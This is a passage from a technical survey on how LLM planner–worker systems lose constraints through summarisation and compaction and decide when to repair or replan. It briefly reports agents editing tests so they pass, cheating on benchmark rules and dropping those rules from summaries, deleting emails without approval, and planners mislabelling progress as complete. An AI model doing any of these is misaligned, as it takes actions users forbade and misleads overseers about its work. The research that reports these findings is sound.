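The web planners that Wu and colleagues tested could see the screen, but many planners see only what their workers report. When a planner relies on these reports, the worker's quality affects both how well the subtask is done and how well it is reported.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, had one model summarise long documents and another answer questions from the summaries. On a set of medical records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter summariser with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%. The comparison somewhat favours the summariser because small models usually have more room to improve. All the models are also now old. The summarisers were given the question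 in advance, whereas a worker often has to write its summary without information about what its planner will need later.

A stronger planner cannot recover a fact that the summary omits, but it may notice the gap and ask. Let $q$ be the chance that a report includes an important fact, $a$ the chance that the planner asks when it is missing, and $c$ the chance that it then gets a correct answer. The planner learns the fact with probability

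$$q + (1-q)\,a\,c.$$

Suppose $q = 0.7$ and $c = 0.8$. A planner that queries one time in ten receives the fact 72% of the time, and one that queries half the time receives it 82% of the time. If better workers raised $q$ to 0.9, even the planner that queries one time in ten would receive it 91% of the time.

Follow-up questions work best when the planner can see that a summary is missing something. Among the summariser errors that He and colleagues examined, 33% of summaries contained no answer and 30% left out necessary details, which a careful reader might notice. The other 36% gave a wrong answer, which can look complete. In the payment example, a strong planner that reads "refunds migrated, all tests pass" may ask whether the worker edited the tests to make them pass, as workers sometimes do. The answer must also still be available. If the system has already cleared the worker's context,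 another worker can find the renamed field in the code, but perhaps not the reason for the change.

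## What summaries lose and how the plan goes wrong

It is better to judge a summary by whether it leads the planner to the same next subtask as the full history would than by how complete it looks.

### When a summary is safe

To pass that test, two histories that call for different next subtasks must not receive the same summary. Let $u^*(h)$ be the right next subtask after history $h$, and $S(h)$ the summary of that history. For any two histories $h$ and $h'$, the condition is

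$$u^*(h) \neq u^*(h') \;\Longrightarrow\; S(h) \neq S(h').$$

If it fails, the planner makes the same choice in both situations, and that choice will be wrong in at least one of them. (When several subtasks would do equally well, it is enough that one of them suits every history behind the summary.)

An accurate summary can fail this condition. Suppose half of the payment services have moved, and the planner reads this accurate summary: "Six services moved, all tests pass, six remain." In one history, a worker has noticed that the payouts service reads amounts written by the subscriptions service, so subscriptions has to move first. In another, the worker has found that the two services share nothing, and payouts should go first because it is more urgent. The summary is the same in both histories, and the planner assigns payouts in both. In the first, payouts will then expect cents while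 subscriptions still writes dollars. A summary that gets the number of tests wrong may do no harm, because no decision depends on that number.

Chittepu and colleagues proposed a looser standard, which compares success rates. A summary can meet it on average and still fail in the one migration where the order matters.

The summary also has to support later decisions because, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out, it is the agent's only record of the history it replaces. For example, a worker moving invoices may read in the manual that the new library cannot issue partial refunds. If subscriptions comes next, this detail doesn't affect the planner's choice. It matters only when the planner reaches refunds, and by then the summariser may have written several more summaries. The summariser therefore has to keep such details before any decision depends on them.

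### Four faults and the subtasks they cause

Summaries go wrong in four main ways, and each can send the planner to a different wrong subtask.

| Fault | What happened | What the planner reads | Wrong subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The user ruled out changes to public interfaces. | Nothing about interfaces | Rename the refund fields to match the new library |
| Distortion | The user wants to approve the removal of the old library. | "The user has approved removing the old library." | Delete the old library |
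| Staleness | Partial refunds failed at first, but an update to the new library has since added them. | "The new library cannot issue partial refunds." | Leave the disputes service on the old library |
| Guess recorded as fact | A worker supposed that only one service issues partial refunds. | "Only the refunds service issues partial refunds." | Move the disputes service without checking it |

In the last three rows, the planner reads a clear statement on the point at issue, so it has even less reason to ask about it.

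Omission and distortion can lead to similar behaviour but need different repairs. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) draws a related distinction between commitment drift, where the goal is missing from later contexts, and binding drift, where the goal and the object it concerns are both present but the agent fails to connect them. For instance, a planner might read that no public interface may change and apply the rule to the new library's interface instead of the services' own. The summary then has to name the files the rule covers, because repeating the rule would not help.

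*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up. DeLM's log of findings may have the same weakness as the add-only stores, since its agents can add entries but not change old ones.

A guess reads as a fact when a summary drops its qualification. A worker might write that only the refunds service seems to issue partial refunds, and that it has not checked the others. A summary of that note can easily keep the claim but drop the "seems" and the mention of unchecked services. Limits on how an agent may use a source can be lost in a similar way. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, systems that consolidated their memories kept claims but dropped such limits in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and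 model.

### What repeated rewriting does to a constraint

Suppose a constraint survives each rewrite of a summary with probability 0.98, and the summary goes through 30 rewrites. The constraint is still there at the end with probability

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

So a summariser that looks nearly perfect at each step loses almost half of the constraints over a long job. If a job has three constraints and their losses are independent, all three survive only 16% of the time.

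Real losses are not independent, partly because some constraints are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them survive every rewrite because the summariser copies them from a list of requirements, and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.96. The average survival rate for the first rewrite is still 0.98, but 65% of constraints now survive all 30. However, the same kinds of constraint get lost in run after run, so repeating the job does not protect them.

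A single bad rewrite can also drop almost everything at once, which *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls context collapse. In its example from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a model kept a growing text of lessons and rewrote all of it at each update. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Agentic Context Engineering (ACE)*, the text was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than with no lessons. To avoid rewriting the whole text, the paper uses one component to draw lessons from successes and failures, and another to merge them into the text as short separate items and remove duplicates.

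*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of repeated loss. On ProgramBench, agents had to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. The first message they received contained three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. After compaction, an agent could see a rule only if its summary repeated it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

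About one of the three rules remained by the tenth summary, whereas fewer than 0.1 would have remained if every rule had survived each rewrite with the same probability as the first (69%). Differences between models probably explain much of this gap. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The averages also depend on which models' runs reached a thirtieth compaction.

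An agent's own conduct may affect what its summaries keep. Where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so the loss of a rule cannot have started the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it. If so, summaries would be most likely to omit the rule in runs where the agent most needs a reminder of it.

### Constraints lost in compaction

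Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it had not (37%).

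Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Distortion may explain why the reduction was not larger. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads both this task and an instruction not to act has to decide which to follow.

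In a larger test, they inserted single constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the conversations. The summaries and other shortened versions kept 17% of the constraints on average. On one dataset, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversation grew. Constraints near the end of the conversation usually survived more often than those at the start. Marking a constraint as important raised retention from 24% to 38% with one of the better summarisers. A rule stated once at the start of a long job, like the one about public interfaces, is therefore among the most likely to be lost.

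In 44 real coding sessions between users and Claude Code, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of the users' constraints survived the next compaction. Differences between summarisers probably explain much of the gap between this figure and the 17% from Wang and colleagues, who mostly tested small open models. Even with constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, their summarisers kept no more than 28.6%.

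The average of 81% covers kinds of constraint that were lost at very different rates. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. The rule about public interfaces belongs to the last group. Salle and colleagues think summaries lose such rules because an agent can continue the task without them.

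These losses barely affect benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The goal of each benchmark task is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its own files. A user's prohibition, however, may exist only in the conversation, in which case the agent can't recover it from those files. This also limits what one can conclude from Belcak and colleagues' finding that compaction does little harm to accuracy.

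The safest place for a constraint is outside the text that the summariser rewrites. If $c$ is a list of constraints, the planner then reads

$$m_{k+1} = \bigl(c,\; S(m_k, h_t)\bigr),$$

where ordinary software copies $c$ unchanged. The number of rewrites no longer matters, and a constraint has to clear only one hurdle, which is getting onto the list. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraint it found. The lists captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. On test questions with two options, agents complied 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% when they had only the compacted text, which is barely better than guessing. A list that captures 93% of constraints does better than a summariser that keeps 98% per rewrite from the fourth rewrite onwards.

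An agent can read a constraint on the list and still break it, and a constraint must come off the list if the user withdraws it. The small model also read only the user's messages, so it would have missed what workers discover, such as the missing partial refunds.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* goes further and suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, destroys constraints. Part of the evidence is a study in which agents solved as many coding tasks when old tool output was replaced with placeholders as they did with summaries. But as Salle and colleagues note, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it. The study therefore does not test the suggestion, which may still be right.

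### Drift when nothing is missing

Agents also go wrong with all the information in front of them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions and split them into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. A maths problem, for example, began with a question about how long someone needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later messages gave the number of snowballs and the rate at which they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average compared with giving the whole instruction at once. (Average scores of 90% and 65%, which they also report, amount to a drop of 28%, so the larger figure presumably averages the drops on separate tasks.)

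As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message, to separate the effect of the turns from any harm from rewording. They found that the models' best attempts were only slightly worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Models often filled gaps with assumptions in the early turns, proposed a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. Once a model went wrong, it usually did not recover.

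A planner receives its information in much the same way, one handoff report at a time. It makes the first plan when it knows least, and its guesses can remain in the plan even after later reports contradict them. Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested these models and found a 33% drop, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Those models are no longer the newest, so the current figure may be lower.

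The hedge fund experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* measure a related problem. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions. Drift at step $t$ was

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in shares that serve the competing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with three quarters of its money in the right shares and a quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed at practically zero. Of the models that took over GPT-4o mini's drifting history after those 30 steps, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to zero.

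In another version, the goal changed partway through. Many models named the new goal correctly and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had bought for the old goal. A planner can fail in the same way if it repeats the user's rule in every new instruction but never restores a field that an earlier worker renamed. Clearer wording helped some models. GPT-5 mini stopped drifting once the instructions said that the agent had to use its entire budget, including shares it already held. In the payment example, the planner could similarly say that the rule also covers services that have already moved.

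Losing context therefore explains only part of the problem. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model broke down in some runs, and these breakdowns showed no clear correlation with the context window filling up.

### How a wrong entry spreads

An error in one worker's report reaches the planner first, which may still catch it. An error in the task ledger affects everyone who works from it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, express this difference with a model from manufacturing, where engineers track how a defect at one station affects the stations after it. For Magentic-One, each stage is an instruction from the planner and the worker's reply:

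$$x_k = F x_{k-1} + B u_k + G x_0 + H z_k + w_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the work after stage $k$, and $F$ determines how much of the previous stage's state carries over. The planner's instruction is $u_k$, and $B$ is its effect. The term $z_k$ is an error that first arises at stage $k$ and enters through $H$, and $w_k$ is random noise. The initial fact sheet and plan are $x_0$. They enter every later stage directly, through $G$, because the planner draws on them throughout.

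For example, let $F$ and $G$ be single numbers, with $F = 0.5$ and $G = 0.2$. An error of size 1 by one worker shrinks by half at each stage, to about 0.06 after four. An error of size 1 in the fact sheet adds 0.2 at every stage, so its total effect settles at $0.2/(1-0.5) = 0.4$ and stays there until the planner corrects the sheet. If the sheet in the payment example wrongly lists "The new library can do everything the old one did" as a verified fact, every worker will start from that mistake.

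In the model fitted to Magentic-One's logs, the average influence of an ordinary instruction on a failure fell from 0.40 one stage later to 0.13 four stages later. The fact sheet's own effect is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues represent it by three counts: verified facts, items to derive or guess, and planned actions. The model therefore cannot distinguish a false fact sheet from a true one with the same three counts. The model also found the exact step at which a failed run went wrong in only 39.3% of cases, compared with 31.5% for GPT-5.5 when it read the whole log at once and 13.6% for random choice.

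Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as an infection. The matrix $A$ records who reads whom, with $a_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise. In each round, an agent that reads the claim from one other agent adopts it with probability $\beta$, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability $\delta$. The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. While few agents hold the claim, their expected number changes each round by a factor of about

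$$1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A),$$

so the error grows when $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$.

If a planner has three workers who exchange messages only with it, $\rho(A) = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. With $\beta = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.3$, $\beta\rho(A)$ is about 0.26, which is less than $\delta$, so the error slowly dies out. If all four agents read each other's entries in a shared memory, $\rho(A) = 3$ and $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.45, so the error grows by about 15% per round at first. Adding workers also raises $\rho(A)$ when all messages go through the planner. With 12 workers, it is about 3.46, which is enough for the error to grow.

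Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six agent frameworks. The notice eventually reached every agent in five of them, including some with reviewers. The fitted $\delta$ was never above 0.025, so the agents almost never corrected the error, while $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. Where the error started mattered as much as AgentSoV's equation would suggest. In two frameworks with a central planner, an error planted in the planner infected the whole system, whereas an error planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

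In a chain where each agent passes its work to the next and nothing comes back, $\rho(A)$ is zero and the growth condition can never hold, but an error can still reach the end of the chain. The fitted values may also overstate how readily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which it had good reason to trust. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as a message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings, but 47% in one. With a phrase such as "per company policy" attached, the rate was 85% to 100% in five of the six frameworks. So $\beta$ depends heavily on how certain a claim sounds, and a summary that changes "seems" to "is" raises it.

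### Labels and links to evidence

Magentic-One's separate headings for facts and guesses are a simple form of typed field. Stricter versions label each entry. In the tests that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, storing an authority label with every memory eliminated the unauthorised actions caused by claims losing their limits. Such a label can stop a planner from treating a worker's guess as the user's decision, if the agent writing the entry labels it correctly.

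Links to evidence let an agent check an entry. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back to the agent that wrote them. It can either verify new claims or pass them on marked as uncertain, and it keeps unverified ones out of the trusted record. The layer stopped the planted error from reaching the final result in at least 89% of runs. It works well against false claims but cannot catch an omission, because there is no claim to check.

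Adding a link to the full record doesn't reliably help an agent. Salle and colleagues saved an agent's whole history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, this barely changed the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agent still had to think to search the file. These scores measure task success, so the file may have preserved more of the rules than they suggest.

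### Memory updated by a separate process

One way to avoid this is to stop relying on the working agent to decide when to search. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) describes MemSidecar, which runs beside the main agent. At the end of each stage or task, it extracts useful facts and progress from the log, checks for duplicates and revises entries that have changed. It can then deliver entries to the agent in two ways. With Hooks, a model writes a condition for an entry in advance, and the system shows the agent that entry whenever the condition holds. With Foresight, a second agent predicts what the main agent will need to look up and fetches it early.

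In the payment example, a hook could deliver the rule about public interfaces whenever a worker is about to edit a file that defines one, so the worker would not have to remember that the rule exists. But the hook covers only the cases its author foresaw, so a change that alters the interface through another file might not trigger it.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MCP-Persona, a set of 173 tasks in simulated personal apps. The main agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Mem0 is a widely used memory system. DSH, the memory in DeepSeek's agent software, was the strongest competing system.

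| Memory | Score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 29.5% | 181 |
| Mem0 with extra retrieval | 35.3% | 330 |
| DSH | 36.5% | 147 |
| DSH with extra retrieval | 39.1% | 283 |
| MemSidecar, Hooks | 41.2% | 83 |
| MemSidecar, Foresight | 44.3% | 110 |

Adding retrieval at the points where an action needed personal information raised both rivals' scores, which suggests that timing accounts for part of the benefit. It also nearly doubled their running time. MemSidecar's performance declined less late in a task. Mem0's pass rate fell by 12.2 points between the early and late stages, compared with 0.7 points for Hooks.

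Updating memory at task boundaries makes sense because the result is complete and the log is still available. But these experiments varied how memory reaches the agent, not when it is written, so they provide no evidence for this timing. They also used one main agent without a separate planner. On MemoryArena, a harder benchmark, even Foresight fully completed fewer than 5% of the travel-planning tasks.

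### Retrieving only what the next decision needs

*ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) addresses staleness directly. Its planner directs a robot that collects drinks containers, some of which move or appear only after the work has begun. The system keeps one current record per container, listing its type, position and status, the system's confidence in the record, and the time and source of the last update. New observations change the record, and the planner does not see the old values.

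The system also uses these fields to decide when to replan. Let $C_t$ be the set of fields that have just changed and $D(P_t)$ the set of fields that the rest of the plan depends on. A change in the records triggers a new plan only if

$$C_t \cap D(P_t) \neq \varnothing.$$

The robot also replans after a failed action or when it has no plan left. In the payment services example, the plan to move every service would depend on a field that records whether the new library can issue partial refunds. As soon as a worker's finding changed that field, the planner would make a global plan update, without waiting for a stall counter. A new test in the invoices service would not interrupt the work. This works only if the plan lists what it depends on, and the most dangerous assumptions are often missing because nobody thought to list them.

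When it plans, the planner receives only a limited number of records, chosen by confidence and nearness to the robot. In 100 simulated runs with 14 containers, false reports and delays, a planner with only the initial map succeeded 62% of the time. Success rose to 97% with every observation and to 100% with up to eight selected records. The difference between 97% and 100% is small enough to be chance. Keeping the state current accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and selecting records mainly shrank the context, by an estimated 95.8%.

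A fixed rule chose the actions in those runs. When GPT-5 mini planned instead, the versions with and without selection each completed all three test runs, and selection reduced input tokens by 14.4%.

Selection can also cause omissions. Xiao and colleagues warn that their ranking may hide a distant object that matters for a later subgoal. In software, which has no obvious equivalent of distance, a ranking by relevance to the next subtask could easily leave out a rule about public interfaces. ADM-Planner stores its task rules separately from the records, so the planner always receives them in full.

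## When a completed subtask does not advance the goal

A planner can go wrong even when its summary is accurate and complete. Suppose all 12 payment services have moved, every handoff report is true and each service passes its own tests. The user may still not have a working payment system.

### Errors that no single service contains

Local checks are cheap and precise. A service's test suite may take only minutes to run, and a failure points to the code that needs repair. But a service can pass its tests and still be faulty. If each service that passes is truly correct with probability 0.97, and the errors are independent, all 12 are correct with probability

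$$0.97^{12} \approx 0.69.$$

About three in ten migrations that report 12 passes to the planner would therefore still include a faulty service. Better tests would lower that rate.

Better tests of individual services do not catch conflicts between services, such as the earlier one over rounding. Time stamps could cause another. Suppose the old library stamped each payment with local time and the new one uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The worker on the charges service stores the new stamps unchanged, but the worker on the payouts service, which adds up each day's payments at midnight, assumes they are still in local time. The change is easy to miss because the field keeps its name and format. Both test suites pass because each worker's test data fit its own assumption, but some payments made near midnight end up in the wrong day's payout. Each service is correct by its own standard,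 but the migration fails because both must use the same convention, whether local time or UTC.

Twelve services form 66 pairs. If each pair has a 0.5% chance of relying on incompatible assumptions, and these conflicts are also independent, 72% of migrations have no such conflict. Multiplying this by the 69% above gives about a 50% chance that the whole migration works.

A global review compares the combined result with the user's goal, so it can catch both a conflict like this one and a plan that was wrong from the start. However, it uses many more tokens. If each service has 30,000 tokens of code to review and the planner rereads all the finished code after each service, it reads about 2.3 million tokens over the migration. A single review at the end takes 360,000 tokens, but by then other services may depend on the mistake. Rereading only the 1,500-token handoff reports after each service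 would take 117,000 tokens, but the reports might not reveal this conflict because neither worker had any reason to mention time zones.

A test that sends one payment through both services would find the error with little effort, if an agent wrote one. Cursor's tolerance of small errors would not help here, because it relies on another agent detecting them.

### Rules for when to replan

Designers have settled on several rules for when a planner should reconsider its plan. Each has a different weakness in the payment example.

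| When the planner replans | Advantage | Weakness in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | It can react to new information at once. | It rereads the plan after every small edit and may drop good parts of it. |
| When a check fails | It spends nothing on replanning while work goes well. | The time zone conflict fails no check. |
| After a set number of stalls | It doesn't abandon a plan over one small error. | Services that keep passing their tests never count as stalls. |
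| Only inside the affected subtask | Finished work elsewhere is safe. | No repair to the refunds service can add partial refunds to the new library. |

Only the first rule would make the planner reconsider its plan during the time zone conflict, and only if the summary mentioned time zones.

Replanning can also drop parts of a plan. Aghzal and colleagues compared web agents' plans with human ones before and after a round of replanning. In plans written in ordinary language, perfect matches with human steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. In plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share of human steps that were missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agents completed considerably more of their subgoals with the new plans, probably because they had explored the websites by then. But subgoal completion is a weak measure of progress toward the overall goal, because a planner can raise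 it by leaving out a difficult step.

### Where local repair stops being worthwhile

Suppose a subtask has failed its check. A local repair costs $r$ and works with probability $p$, while a global plan update costs $g$. If the repair fails, the planner has to replan after all, and by then other workers have done further work, worth $w$, that the new plan discards. The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{local}} = r + (1-p)(g+w), \qquad C_{\text{global}} = g,$$

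so local repair is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{r+w}{g+w}.$$

For example, suppose repairing the refunds service takes 40,000 tokens and a new plan takes 240,000, including work that workers must redo. If waiting wastes another 160,000 tokens, the better choice changes at $p = 0.5$.

Each failed repair is evidence that the plan itself is wrong, so $p$ falls with each failure. Suppose the planner is initially 80% sure the plan is sound, and a repair works 70% of the time under a sound plan and never under a wrong one. The first repair has a 56% chance of working and is worth trying. If it fails, a second has a 38% chance, and the planner should replan. If waiting wasted only 20,000 tokens, replanning would be the better choice only when the chance fell below 23%. The planner should then try a second repair but not a third, which would have a 19% chance. A fixed stall limit would allow the same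 number of repairs in both cases.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out a fuller version in which the choice depends on how deep the damage goes. The depth $d$ is the share of the remaining plan that is broken or depends on something broken. Repair is better than replanning as long as

$$c_R(d) + \Delta(d) + \sigma n\,\delta_R(d) < c_P + \sigma n\,\delta_P.$$

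Here $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the resources needed to repair and to replan, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one. The plan has $n$ actions, $\delta_R$ and $\delta_P$ measure how much each option changes the plan per action, and $\sigma$ is the penalty for each unit of change. Tewari includes this penalty because people may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it. If neither option is worthwhile, the agent should abandon the goal or hand it back to a person.

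With Tewari's illustrative values and a plan of 30 actions, replanning becomes better than repair at $d = 0.32$ when $\sigma$ is 0 and at $d = 0.65$ when $\sigma$ is 0.25. When $\sigma$ is above about 0.67, repair is better at any depth. As models make new plans easier to produce, $c_P$ approaches zero, and the main reason left to keep a damaged plan is that others depend on it, as do the three workers in the payment migration who have already started their subtasks.

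The number of services a fault puts in doubt also depends on how the plan links them. If each of the 12 services depends on the one before it, a fault in a randomly chosen service puts 6.5 services in doubt on average, counting the faulty one. In three separate chains of four services the average is 2.5, and if all 12 are independent it is 1. A planner that arranges the work in parallel can therefore rely on local repair more often. These are worst-case averages, because later services are unaffected if the repair restores exactly what they need.

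Measuring the damage also uses tokens. According to Tewari, it is worthwhile only if the damage could plausibly fall on either side of the flip point. If faults are nearly always deep, the planner may as well replan every time. Repeated repairs can also make a plan harder to work with, so a planner that has made many of them should start over more readily.

Tewari tested the mathematics on thousands of randomly generated cases, which is not evidence that real agents' costs behave this way. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from travel planning. It tested several methods on 500 accepted itineraries in which one flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. In 125 of them no valid repair existed, and the right answer was to recognise this. One method used Gemini 3.8 Flash and a formal solver to build a new itinerary. Another, which used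 no language model, repaired the smallest affected part and widened the repair only if that failed.

| | New itinerary | Hierarchical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handled correctly | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Average number of changes | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of the old itinerary kept | 65% | 93% |

Success differed by only one case, so for isolated faults repair worked about as well as replanning and changed far less of the itinerary. When several bookings failed at once, full replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate, which fits the idea that a new plan works better when more of the old one has failed. The comparison probably exaggerates how much replanning has to discard, because the solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary.

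All these calculations start once an agent knows something has gone wrong. No agent knows this in the time zone example, so it matters what the planner compares the work with.

### Task-Decoupled Planning: repair inside one node

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) confines most replanning to one subtask. In its system, Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), the planner builds a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, as MechMath's planner does. Each subtask has its own local plan, and the agents working on it receive only its description, its history and the results it depends on. After every action, the planner marks the subtask as completed, failed or needing more steps, and decides whether to revise the local plan. The planner is prompted to keep replanning to a minimum.

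In one example, a traveller with a budget of $1,900 wants to visit two cities in Illinois. The flight node finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it looks for other transport while the accommodation search continues. Letting that search continue saves work, but the nodes share a budget. If the journey home costs more than the flight would have, the accommodation node may spend money that is no longer available.

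TDP's second mechanism for such cases runs after each batch of nodes finishes. The planner checks whether the results contradict the graph's assumptions, and can add new nodes or remove or rewrite unfinished ones. The prompt does not let it rewrite completed nodes or add a node that resembles one, so TDP is poorly suited to fixing a completed subtask that rests on a wrong assumption. In the payment migration, the planner might notice the time zone conflict after the charges service had finished and pass the convention on to an unfinished payouts service. If both services had finished in the same batch, it would have to add a repair node whose description differed from those of the completed nodes.

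Li and colleagues tested TDP with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, both now old models. They compared it with ReAct, which chooses one action at a time, and Plan-and-Act, which revises a global plan.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 57% | 73% |
| HotpotQA accuracy, GPT-4o | 73% | 48% | 69% |
| ScienceWorld reward, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
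| ScienceWorld reward, GPT-4o | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 |

TDP clearly beat the global planner on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, and generated 70% to 82% fewer tokens on these two benchmarks. It did about as well as ReAct, but the token comparison leaves ReAct out. TDP was never tested without local repair or without graph revision, so the results don't show which part mattered.

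On the third benchmark, TravelPlanner, TDP with DeepSeek-V3.2 delivered a plan for 116 of 120 trips and met 60% of the common-sense constraints, but only one plan met every requirement. With GPT-4o, none did. The other methods produced at most three such plans, so confining repairs to nodes is unlikely to be the main cause of the low success rate. A trip has to satisfy all its constraints together, and an average over single constraints does not show how rarely that happens.

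### C-World: checking the trace against subgoals

*C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a system for building test environments for agents, with 5,571 tools from 204 applications. Its planner compares the worker's trace with a graph of subgoals it drew up before the work began. After each step, the planner marks the current subgoal as complete or pending, and sends corrections when the worker strays or stalls. The run ends when every subgoal is complete, or when it reaches a limit on turns or inaction.

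Xi and colleagues ran nine models on 50 long tasks, using the same model as planner and worker each time. The initial plans scored 7.7 to 8.7 out of 10 for how well they matched a reference breakdown of the task, and between 85% and 93% of tool calls succeeded. But judges gave no model more than 4.75 out of 10 for how completely it had done what the user asked, and GPT-4o mini got 1.13. So the agents could plan sensible subgoals and make mostly successful tool calls without completing the user's task.

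Inaccurate progress labels from the planner were part of the problem. An outside evaluator compared the labels with the tool logs and scored their accuracy out of 10, from 5.6 for GPT-5.2 to 7.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. The run can end once all the labels read "complete", so a wrong label can end it early.

Some errors leave a trace that looks normal. C-World deliberately disrupts some tool calls, either by making a tool unavailable or by changing a result without an error message. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched to a different approach in 84% of cases when a tool was unavailable, but in only 55% when a result was altered. GPT-5.2 did so in 71% and 30% of cases, respectively. A plausible but false result gives neither the agent nor a planner that checks the trace much reason to reconsider.

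The planner also can't check for a subgoal that it left out of the graph. In the payment migration, a graph with one subgoal per service would be complete once all 12 had moved, even if they handled time zones differently. Requirements that span several subgoals are hard to represent in such a graph. Even the best model resolved only 35.5% of the trade-offs between competing aims in the way the user's request implied. The planner and worker also run on the same model, so they may share a misunderstanding.

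There is little evidence that this planner helps. Xi and colleagues present one comparison as a test of it. They rank the models after the first turn, before the planner can intervene, and again at the end. Gemini 3 Pro rose four places and GPT-5.2 fell five. But a model can only rise in a ranking if another falls, so these shifts can't show an overall benefit. If the scores behind the two rankings are on the same scale, seven of the nine models scored lower at the end than after the first turn. A proper test would run the same tasks to the end without the planner.

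### Consistent Plan-Act: comparing beliefs before acting

A worker can follow its instructions and still fail because it and the planner read the situation differently. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors. In one Sokoban game, the plan was for the worker to walk round to the left side of a box. The planner had correctly identified that the box was directly above the player, but the worker took that square for empty floor, so it moved up and pushed the box against a wall.

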